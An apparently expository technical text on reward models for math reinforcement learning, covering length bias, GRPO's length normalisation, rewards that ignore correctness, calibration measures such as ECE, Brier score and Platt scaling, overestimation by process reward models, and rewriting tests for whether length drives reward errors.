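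The experiment's main limitation is that it didn't include a reward model with a strong length bias. The researchers also tried two smaller reward models on chat prompts and reached 78.6% and 80.0% on MATH500, but both came from the same Skywork series and had the same preference data. A reward model that prefers the long wrong solution in 70% of Hard comparisons might give very different results. The experiment shows that a good current reward model can train a policy on moderately difficult math for a short time, but not that length bias is harmless.

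### Accuracy gains from a reward that never checks the answer

An increase in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the reward recognised correct answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on math with rewards that ignored correctness. One reward checked only whether the answer had a valid mathematical format. Another added a length term, which rose until the response filled half of the 3,072-token limit, then fell and became negative near the limit. A response with a format error could earn at most zero.

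The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 after training on DeepScaleR, a set of 17,000 math problems. The headings of the last three columns give the reward used in training.

| Policy | Before training | Correct answer | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
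| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The reward for format and length matched or beat the reward for correct answers on the two smaller Qwen models, and came within three points of it on the other Qwen models. Its apparent advantage on the 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, and two of them account for more than half of the difference in the average. Format alone did considerably worse than correctness on the Llama and Mistral models.

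Xin and colleagues argue that this kind of training mainly brings out abilities the language model already has. Most of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model came within about 15 steps, as it learned to write concise solutions in a standard form. After that, training on format alone hardly improved the model further.

An even simpler explanation for part of the improvement may be the prompt template, the standard text that surrounds a question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same Qwen model with different templates. The model solved 50.6% of MATH500 with the template that Xin and colleagues used, and 69.0% with no template. Training with the format reward raised accuracy on MATH500 from 50.8% to 72.6%, so removing the template would have achieved most of that gain without training.

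These results make the experiment with the Skywork reward model harder to interpret, because a reward can raise a base model's accuracy by 7 points either by favouring correct solutions or by encouraging the model to finish its answers cleanly. About half of the Skywork run's improvement on MATH500 was already present after a single pass through the training problems, which took only four iterations. The researchers checked whether better formatting explained the gain, and found that wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.8% of responses while format errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.4%. But they counted repetitive and unfinished responses as wrong reasoning, so some of that fall could come from cleaner output.

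The length term worked because it stopped rewarding extra length once a response reached half the limit. When Xin and colleagues removed the penalty for exceeding that point, responses quickly grew to the maximum length and were cut off. A solution cut off before its answer can't be correct, however good its reasoning. But Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy overconfident and less accurate on factual questions.

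### Long responses that the reward doesn't cause

A policy can also learn to write long wrong answers when a perfect verifier supplies the reward. The cause is a detail of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

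Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones have −1.

In the common form of the algorithm, the loss then averages over the tokens of each response. Each token in a wrong response receives 1/200 of the penalty if the response has 200 tokens, but only 1/2,000 if it has 2,000. As Liu, Chen and colleagues explain, training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong response much less than those of a short one. For correct responses, the same division favours short solutions because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

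Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of each response's length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems and a verifier that returned 1 or 0. Under both, responses became longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter.

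The researchers found the same problem in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though PPO's published formula doesn't divide by length. The experiment with the Skywork reward model weighted all tokens in a batch equally, so this problem doesn't affect its comparison of lengths.

A separate experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. The size of the effect depends on how often the policy succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy tends to shorten responses and low accuracy to lengthen them, and that the two roughly balance in ordinary GRPO. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole responses. In the small GSM8K test in *R²PO*, 100 steps of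 GRPO left the average length of correct answers at 212 tokens and raised that of wrong answers by only 5%, from 281 to 295. Longer training could have a larger effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small length bonus in the reward. Suppose four responses are all correct, and the reward adds 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 points for their length. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The longest response then gets a larger advantage than a correct response does in the group where half the answers are wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that combine correctness with length or format. When all responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, the secondary reward determines the entire update. A learned reward with a slight length bias could do the same on problems that the policy always solves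 or never solves.

Longer responses during training aren't necessarily a fault. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and its developers attribute this to the model learning to check its work and try other approaches. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the loss may have contributed to the growth. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because accuracy and response length both jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. Tracking the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately gives a better indication of whether extra length is useful than the overall average does. If only the wrong responses keep growing while accuracy stays the same, the extra tokens aren't helping the policy solve problems.

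## How is a reward signal's calibration measured against correct answers?

Developers can test a reward model's confidence before they use its scores for selection or training. They need problems with known answers, a policy to write solutions, and a verifier to check them. If a margin of 2 between two responses' scores corresponds to a probability of 0.88, the higher-scoring response should be the correct one in about 88% of pairs with that margin.

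### Collecting labelled responses

The test has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each problem from the policy.
2. Label each response as correct or incorrect with the verifier.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities.
5. Compare the probabilities with the labels.

The responses should come from the policy that the reward model will score in practice, because another policy makes different mistakes. A policy's mistakes also change during training, so a good calibration result at the start may not last.

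If the policy writes eight solutions to the pen problem and three are correct, matching each correct solution with each incorrect one gives 15 pairs. Four correct solutions would give 16 pairs and one would give seven, so problems of medium difficulty count more in the results unless each problem gets equal weight. Problems that the policy always or never solves give no pairs.

The 15 pairs also share the same eight solutions, so they contain much less information than 15 pairs from different problems. Anyone who fits a formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest should therefore keep all responses to a problem in the same part, as Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) did in *Distributional Process Reward Models*.

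### Three questions, three probabilities

The right way to turn scores into probabilities depends on the question:

| Question | Probability | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is correct? | σ(r(A) − r(B)) for A | Exactly one is correct |
| Which of several responses is correct? | e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(N)) for response i | Exactly one is correct |
| Is this response correct? | σ(a × r + b), with a and b fitted to labelled responses | The same a and b suit every prompt |

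The softmax extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two responses. If solutions A and B score 1 and 3, B's probability is 0.88. Adding two more solutions with scores of 1 and 0 lowers it to 0.76. Ordinary samples from a policy may include several correct responses, and the softmax then gives wrong probabilities. For example, eight correct solutions with equal scores would get 0.125 each. The softmax therefore needs test sets with exactly one correct response per problem.

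Neither formula allows for every response being wrong. The formula for a single response does, but it requires labels. It is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who published it in 1999. The developer chooses a and b to make the verifier's labels as probable as possible. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, for example, a score of 3 becomes a probability of 0.38 and a score of 1 becomes 0.18. Roitman lists two uses that need a fitted probability like this: routing, which sends some questions to a different model, and safety gating, which blocks responses below a threshold.

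Preference training allows all the scores for a prompt x to shift by a constant C(x), so the ideal b could differ between prompts. Fitting a separate b for each subject, such as algebra or geometry, helps if the constants differ between subjects, but not if they differ between problems within a subject.

"Calibrated reward" has an unrelated meaning in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025). There, a response's calibrated reward is the fraction of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If the starting policy never solves a problem, its highest-scoring wrong solution would still have a calibrated reward close to 1.

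### The measures and a worked example

Most measures of calibration first group cases with similar predicted probabilities. A reliability diagram plots each group's average predicted probability (its confidence) on the horizontal axis and its share of correct cases (its accuracy) on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

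For n cases, let pᵢ be the stated probability for case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The main measures are

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / n) × |accuracy − confidence|

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) × sum of [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

AUROC = P(correct scores above incorrect) + ½ P(they tie).

Lower is better for the first three and higher is better for AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score and log loss can be computed without grouping the forecasts. Log loss increases much more sharply than the Brier score for confident mistakes. A wrong forecast of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6 and a Brier score of 0.98, while a wrong forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of 1.6 and a Brier score of 0.64.

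Suppose a reward model compares 300 pairs of math solutions, each with one correct solution. The pairs fall into three groups of 100 according to the model's confidence in the solution it scores higher:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is (0.02 + 0.12 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.107, an average gap of 10.7 percentage points. The model is overconfident, especially in the group where its confidence is highest. The 2-point gap in the first group could easily be chance, since accuracy measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points. With 20 pairs per group, the standard error would be about 11 points, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show a sizeable ECE.

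The model picks the correct solution in 203 of the 300 pairs, or 67.7%. A forecaster who ignored the margins and stated a confidence of 0.677 for every pair would have only one group. Confidence and accuracy would be equal in that group, so the ECE would be 0, but the forecast would be useless for deciding which of the model's choices to trust. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that measures based on groups can unfairly reward this behaviour.

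The next table compares the original model with three other forecasts for the same pairs.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.107 | 0.229 | 0.692 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Always 0.677 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.629 |
| Each group's accuracy: 0.58, 0.68, 0.77 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.615 |

ECE can't distinguish the last two forecasts, but the Brier score and log loss both favour the one that separates more reliable choices from less reliable ones. They can do this because they are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q is

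(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The second term remains even for a perfect forecast, so a good Brier score on hard problems is usually above zero.

The original model scored worse than the constant forecast of 0.677 under both rules. Its margins carry some information about which choices are right, but its overconfidence worsened its scores by more than that information improved them. Its log loss is almost the same as that of a forecast of 0.5 for every pair.

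AUROC measures ranking, not the accuracy of the stated probabilities, and it can be misleading when solutions to different problems are pooled. Suppose a policy solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. A reward model gives every solution to the easy problem a 3 and every solution to the hard one a 1. The pooled AUROC is 0.875, but the model would be useless for best-of-N selection because it gives all solutions to the same problem the same score. Calculating AUROC within each problem and averaging the results avoids this. The pooled figure is more relevant when a developer wants one acceptance threshold for all prompts.

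### What rescaling can and can't repair

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by a constant T before applying the σ function. The margins in the example are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. Log loss is lowest when T is about 2.2, which changes the confidences to 0.55, 0.65 and 0.79 and lowers the ECE from 0.107 to 0.028. No single T corrects all three groups exactly, because the first requires T = 1.3 and the last requires T = 2.4.

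Platt scaling adds a constant b and fits better. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.21, the confidences become 0.59, 0.67 and 0.78, and the ECE falls to 0.009. However, when two responses in a pair have equal scores, this positive b would give each a 55% chance of being the correct one, for a total of 110%. Leaving out b prevents this.

Single responses have no such symmetry, so b is usually necessary. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested both methods on the confidence of language models that revise code. It describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling without the constant, and reports that temperature scaling could raise ECE by as much as 0.19. It concludes that there is little reason to restrict the fit to one parameter.

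Rescaling doesn't improve the reward model's choices. The model in the example still picks the wrong solution in 97 of 300 pairs, and best-of-N returns the same responses. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) notes that neither method changes the order of the confidences, so higher confidence must already go with higher accuracy for either to work. On pairs where a reward model usually prefers the wrong solution, Platt scaling can fit a negative value for *a*. This reverses the ranking, which helps only while the model keeps making the same mistake.

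A single formula also can't correct errors that differ between cases with the same margin. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.80 on 50 algebra problems, of which it gets 92% right, and on 50 geometry problems, of which it gets 44% right. Its overall accuracy is 68%. Rescaling the confidence to 0.68 gives a very low ECE, but the model is now underconfident on algebra and still badly overconfident on geometry. Accuracy can differ in the same way between pairs where the correct answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

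### Results for complete responses

On RewardBench 2, Thies and colleagues applied the softmax to the scores of four candidate responses per prompt, only one of them correct. They left out the Ties category, where several responses can be correct. They pooled the four probabilities from every prompt and calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins. ECE was less closely related to accuracy in math than in most other categories.

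The paper's explanation for the weak correlation on math is that a small error can ruin a whole solution. This is plausible, but the result doesn't test it. The correlation compares the models' ranking by ECE with their ranking by accuracy in each category. A weak correlation on math means a model's ECE is a poor guide to its accuracy there, but it doesn't show how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on the math problems.

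This ECE is also hard to compare with the ECE for pairs. The predicted probabilities and the outcomes both add up to 1 for each prompt, so with N candidates the pooled ECE can't exceed 2/N. The limit is 0.5 for four candidates and 0.03 for 64. A model that scored all four candidates equally would give each a probability of 0.25 and have an ECE of 0. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs, and regard a value above about 0.1 as clear evidence of poor calibration. The model in the worked example would slightly exceed that.

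In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot responses, using each user's next message to grade the response on four levels from rejection to satisfaction. To test calibration, they took pairs from the Normal comparisons of RM-Bench, fitted Platt scaling to the margins of half of them and measured ECE on the other half. ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for the older model ArmoRM. Choices with larger margins were also more accurate. Accuracy was 87% on the half of the pairs with the largest margins, compared with 77% over all pairs for the smaller version of WildReward and 78% for the larger one.

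An ECE below 3% after fitting two parameters shows that the margins can be converted into good probabilities, but it doesn't show that the raw margins were calibrated. The test pairs also closely resembled the fitting pairs, since both halves mixed chat, code, math and safety, and the two responses in each pair had the same style. The larger WildReward model was right in 78.4% of Normal comparisons but only 69.7% of Hard ones, where the wrong response is more elaborate, so the fitted formula may well overstate the probability that the higher-scoring response is correct in those cases.

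Peng and colleagues also measured AUROC across prompts, on 948 held-out conversations. WildReward did considerably better than models trained on preference pairs, as expected of a model trained on absolute grades. But this is weak evidence about correctness, because the labels recorded whether users were satisfied and came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another then follows from the two sets of ratings. An additional training method uses labels of good, normal and bad to push each response's ratings into the matching third of the scale. The researchers measured ECE on RewardBench by comparing the predicted tier with labels checked by GPT-4o and people:

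| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal model, trained with quality tiers | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These tiers are judgments of quality, not verified answers, so the 5.2% doesn't mean that the model's confidence matches its correctness on math. The baseline appears to be the language model before any reward training, which makes an improvement easier to show. The figures also don't show whether the best model became less confident. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which would be 96.3% for the baseline and 96.1% for the best model. Almost all of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

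In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores for code directly with test results. The models read a coding agent's whole attempt to fix a software problem and predict "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The researchers trained the models on attempts that had passed or failed tests, not on preferences, so the score already estimates the chance that a single response is correct. For the evaluation, a policy attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 32 times.

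Two early versions were almost equally good at selection. Choosing the best of 32 attempts raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points with one and 4.5 points with the other. But one version was worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones, with an AUROC 0.095 lower, and its ECE was three times as high. When Shum and colleagues used the two for reinforcement learning, training with that version collapsed, while the better-calibrated one led to steady improvement. Because the versions differed in both AUROC and ECE, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. It does show that testing only best-of-N selection can miss a serious problem.

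In another experiment in the same paper, calibration changed greatly while ranking hardly did. The experiment kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. On attempts by the policy Qwen3-Coder-Max, a reward model trained with two successes per failure had an ECE of 0.121, while one trained with one success per eight failures had an ECE of 0.541. AUROC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and the share of problems solved with best-of-32 selection fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%. ECE probably rose because a network trained mostly on failures learns to predict low probabilities of success, while this policy solves 67% of the problems on its first attempt. Platt scaling could correct much of an error like this by changing b.

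### Testing scores for partial solutions

A process reward model scores a solution after each step, when there is no final answer to check. Researchers therefore estimate how likely the policy is to succeed from that point. They give the policy the problem and the steps so far, have it complete the solution several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. If two of eight do, the estimated chance of success is 0.25. They then compare this estimate with the reward model's score.

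*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that such estimates are noisy, because another eight completions might give a different count. If the true chance is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight completions and 0.125 with 16, the number used in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026). The noise largely averages out of ECE when groups are big, but it adds about 0.03 to the Brier score when the true chance is 0.5 and there are eight completions.

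Park and colleagues had six language models write eight solutions to each problem, then generated eight completions from every step of each solution. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at the time the best small open process reward model on the PRMBench benchmark. For each language model, the table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the process reward model's ECE on that language model's partial solutions. The AIME problems come from the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

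| Language model | MATH500 solved | ECE on MATH500 | AIME solved | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

Nearly all the large errors were overestimates. Park and colleagues also calculated a version of the Brier score that counts only overestimation. Overestimation accounts for 71% to 92% of the full score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. In the worst case, the scores were wrong by about 51 percentage points on average.

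Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker language models and harder problems. The MATH500 results fit the claim about weaker models, since ECE is highest for the two Llama models that solve the fewest problems. On AIME the pattern is almost reversed, with the lowest ECE for Llama-3.2-1B and the highest for R1-Qwen-7B. This may be because the weakest model's attempts at competition problems are visibly poor and get low scores, while a stronger model writes convincing steps that don't lead to a correct answer.

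The overestimation may come partly from the test measuring something different from what the score was trained to predict. A first step can be correct even if the policy has almost no chance of solving the problem. That chance also depends on which language model continues the solution, and a process reward model doesn't receive that information.

Some training labels would produce overestimates even if training worked perfectly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common kinds of label for a partial solution. A soft label is the share of sampled completions that are correct, while a hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct. If each completion has a 20% chance of being correct, at least one of eight will be correct 83% of the time. A model trained on hard labels would learn to score this partial solution at about 0.83 instead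 of 0.20.

In a later test of the same process reward model with the same six language models, Ma and colleagues again found strong overestimation, but with larger errors, with ECE ranging from 0.17 to 0.44 on MATH500 and from 0.56 to 0.77 on AIME. Differences in how the studies formed their groups can't fully explain the larger errors, because the Brier scores were higher too. The evidence that the model overestimates is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it does.

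Overestimation matters when developers use the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this gives 44 attempts at p = 0.1 and two at p = 0.9. Park and colleagues applied the formula before the language model had written anything, with a maximum of 64 attempts. On MATH500, the original scores gave an average of about one attempt per problem, which is enough only if p is at least 0.99. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. After recalibration, it solved 46.2% with about 64% as many attempts. Process reward models aren't usually used to score a solution with no steps, so this is probably an extreme case.

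Park and colleagues recalibrated the process reward model by training parts of it further, rather than by rescaling its scores. Using 500 problems from the MATH training set, they trained it to predict a low, a middle and a high estimate of the chance of success. Temperature scaling and similar methods often helped with Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances the reward model overestimated fairly uniformly, but typically failed on AIME. The additional training lowered the ECE on AIME to between 0.004 and 0.098. Some of this success was easy to achieve, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems and a reward model that always predicted failure would also have an ECE of about 0.004.

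Ma and colleagues left the process reward model unchanged and trained a separate network to convert its scores and internal states into a range of probable success rates. This reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, but ECE on AIME remained between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. They also found their method can't produce useful estimates when the process reward model ranks solutions unreliably.

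## How can one tell whether length is causing the error?

Suppose a reward model compares 200 pairs of math solutions, each with one correct solution, and states a confidence of 0.80 in every choice. Sorting the choices by length gives this result:

| Solution chosen | Choices | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| The shorter one | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
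| All choices | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0 |

Over all 200 choices, confidence and accuracy match exactly, so the expected calibration error is 0. But the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points when it chooses the longer solution and underconfident by 15 when it chooses the shorter one. At a confidence of 0.80, 20 of the 100 longer choices should be wrong, but 35 are.

This pattern suggests that length raises the scores, but it could have other causes. Developers can use several tests to find the cause, some of which rule out more alternatives than others.

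### Correlation across all prompts

The easiest test is to correlate length with reward across the responses to all prompts. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The reward model preferred the longest of the five for 30.8% of the prompts. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the model's decisions, although the longest response won about one and a half times as often as the 20% expected by chance. Neither figure shows whether the longer responses were better.

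Pooling responses from different prompts also mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant C(x), and that a linear measure of how much the reward relies on length changes with this constant.

The pooled figure can be misleading. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found a pooled rank correlation of 0.37 between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and response length, but the model's accuracy fell by 25 points when they lengthened the correct GSM8K solutions. Both results can be true because the two tests used different responses, but someone relying on the correlation alone would have seen a clear preference for long responses and chosen the wrong correction.

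On math, the pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign, because difficulty affects both length and correctness. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models attempt each problem in a test set ten times. On MATH, correct responses averaged 2,460 tokens for one model and 2,907 for the other, while wrong ones averaged 6,106 and 6,521. Responses were shortest on problems that a model always solved and longest on those it never solved. The 8,000-token limit probably widens the gap, because a response that reaches it is long and usually has no final answer.

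Suppose a reward model gives 4 points for a correct solution and half a point for every 100 tokens:

| Problem | Tokens | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | Yes | 4.5 |
| Easy | 200 | Yes | 5.0 |
| Hard | 400 | No | 2.0 |
| Hard | 500 | No | 2.5 |

The pooled correlation between length and reward is −0.87, even though the model was built to reward length. Difficulty confounds this correlation, because harder problems lead to longer solutions and more errors, and the errors lower the reward.

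### Correlation within a prompt

Comparing solutions to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, along with the constant C(x). In the table, the longer solution to each problem has the higher reward, so the within-problem correlation is +1. With more solutions per problem, one can subtract each problem's average length and average reward and correlate what remains. As with AUROC, the within-problem figure is more relevant to best-of-N selection than the pooled one.

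But this test doesn't hold correctness fixed. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions to each of 300 competition problems from each of ten reasoning models. For most of the models, shorter solutions to the same problem tended to be correct more often, most consistently on the harder problems. Even a perfect verifier's scores for those models' solutions would therefore correlate negatively with length within a problem.

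It follows that a correlation of zero can hide a preference for length. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for correctness and 0.2 points per 100 tokens, and the share of correct solutions falls by 10 percentage points with every 100 tokens. The average change in reward per 100 tokens is then

0.2 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.

The test shows no relation, even though a wrong solution more than 1,000 tokens longer than a correct one would outscore it. The newer reward models could likewise give a small bonus for length despite their near-zero correlations on GSM8K, since the wrong solutions there tend to be slightly longer.

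A single correlation also assumes a straight-line relation. Su and colleagues ranked ten responses to each problem by length and found that accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth-shortest, depending on the model and test set, and then declined. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a similar peak near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses, but only on problems that the model solved some of the time; length made little difference on easy and very hard ones. Plotting average reward over several ranges of length would show a curve that the correlation misses.

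### Regression with correctness held fixed

If a verifier has labelled every solution, a regression can separate the two effects. For solution j to problem i, the model is

reward(i, j) = αᵢ + β × correct(i, j) + γ × length(i, j) + error.

Each problem has its own constant αᵢ, which absorbs difficulty and C(x). The variable "correct" is 1 or 0, so β is the number of points that correctness adds at a given length, and γ is the number that each unit of length adds when correctness is held fixed. In the last example, the regression would recover β = 2 and γ = 0.2 per 100 tokens. Dividing β by γ gives how much longer a wrong solution must be to score the same as a correct one, which is 1,000 tokens here.

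Problems that the policy always or never solves still help estimate γ, because their solutions vary in length but not in correctness. Adding a correct × length term shows whether length affects the reward differently for correct and wrong solutions. The standard errors need to account for several solutions coming from the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that ignoring such grouping made the standard error on one reading test about three times too small.

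A positive γ still doesn't prove that length raises the score. Long solutions also contain more headings, more checks and more abandoned attempts, and if the regression omits these features, γ includes their effects. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted correctness more consistently than length did. A reward model might likewise respond to such steps instead of to length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, such coefficients depend on both the reward model and the particular set of responses, so γ can change when the policy does.

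The verifier also checks only the final answer, so two solutions that reach $27 count as equally correct even if only one explains why the teacher needs a ninth pack. If the longer solutions tend to have better reasoning, γ partly measures a legitimate preference for that reasoning.

### Calibration split by length

Splitting the calibration test by length, as in the opening table, measures how far the stated confidence is from the truth. A developer could use the result to lower the probability to 0.65 whenever the model chooses the longer solution and raise it to 0.95 otherwise. But this result isn't enough to show that the reward model favours length.

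Because correct solutions are usually shorter, a reward model that ignores length can be right less often when it chooses the longer solution than when it chooses the shorter one. In the opening example, the correct solution is the longer one in 70 pairs (65 + 5) and the shorter one in 130 (35 + 95). Suppose a second model ignores length and is right in 80% of both groups. It would choose the longer solution 82 times and be right 56 times (68%). It would choose the shorter one 118 times and be right 104 times (88%), a gap of 20 points.

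Sorting the pairs by which solution is correct avoids this problem:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 93% (65 of 70) | 73% (95 of 130) |
| Ignores length | 80% (56 of 70) | 80% (104 of 130) |

The first model favours the longer solution or something that accompanies length. Pairs with a longer correct solution might also be easier to judge. Ruling out the other explanations requires an experiment that changes the length.

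### Rewriting a solution

Length and content vary together in natural responses, so Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create pairs that rarely occur naturally. They take two responses that a reward model has ranked and rewrite one several times, keeping its meaning but matching the length of the other. A classifier checks whether the meaning has changed. If more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions reverse the ranking, they conclude that length drove the original choice.

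To apply the test to the pen problem, one would shorten solution B to about the length of solution A and keep its answer of $25. If the reward model then scores A higher, B had scored higher because of its extra length or something else removed with it. If B still scores higher, the error has some other cause.

Kim and colleagues also use a simpler rule, which counts an error as caused by length whenever a model prefers a longer response with worse content. On math, this rule attributes too many errors to length, because a reward model that can't check the answer will often choose the wrong solution even when both solutions are equally long. The reversals need a control, since almost any rewording can reverse a margin of 0.01. Rewriting the same response without changing its length would show how often rewording alone causes a reversal.

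Such a control can reveal large side effects. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) studied how shortening a language model's earlier reasoning affects its later output. For comparison, the researchers paraphrased the reasoning while keeping 90–110% of the words. The number of successful runs fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69, so rewriting caused failures even when the length stayed about the same. This experiment didn't involve a reward model, but testing one depends on the same kind of rewriting.

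The model used to lengthen solutions can also affect their scores. Fein and colleagues calculated how typical each of 4,800 responses was of a given language model's writing, compared with nine other models, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B. If Qwen2.5-7B lengthened the solutions in a test, their scores might rise because of its style rather than their length.

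*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by rewriting responses in both directions. It adds the feature named in an explanation to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the explanation as confirmed only if the first score rises and the second falls. If rewriting itself raises all scores, the first condition becomes easier to meet but the second becomes harder. For one reward model, 46% of the explanations GPT-4o proposed met the first condition, but only 36% met both. Plausible explanations of a reward model's preferences are therefore often wrong, so an explanation based on length needs the same testing as any other.

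### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel the side effects by comparing one rewrite with another. A language model changes a response's length and then changes it back, and the original drops out of the comparison. The estimated effect of length is

- for an originally short response: score of the long rewrite − score of that rewrite shortened again
- for an originally long response: score of the short rewrite lengthened again − score of the short rewrite.

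Averaging the score differences over all responses gives the overall effect of length. Separate averages for the originally short and originally long responses may differ, since expanding a terse answer may change the score more than trimming a wordy one. If rewriting always corrects spelling and this adds 2 points, both scores include those 2 points, so subtracting one score from the other removes them.

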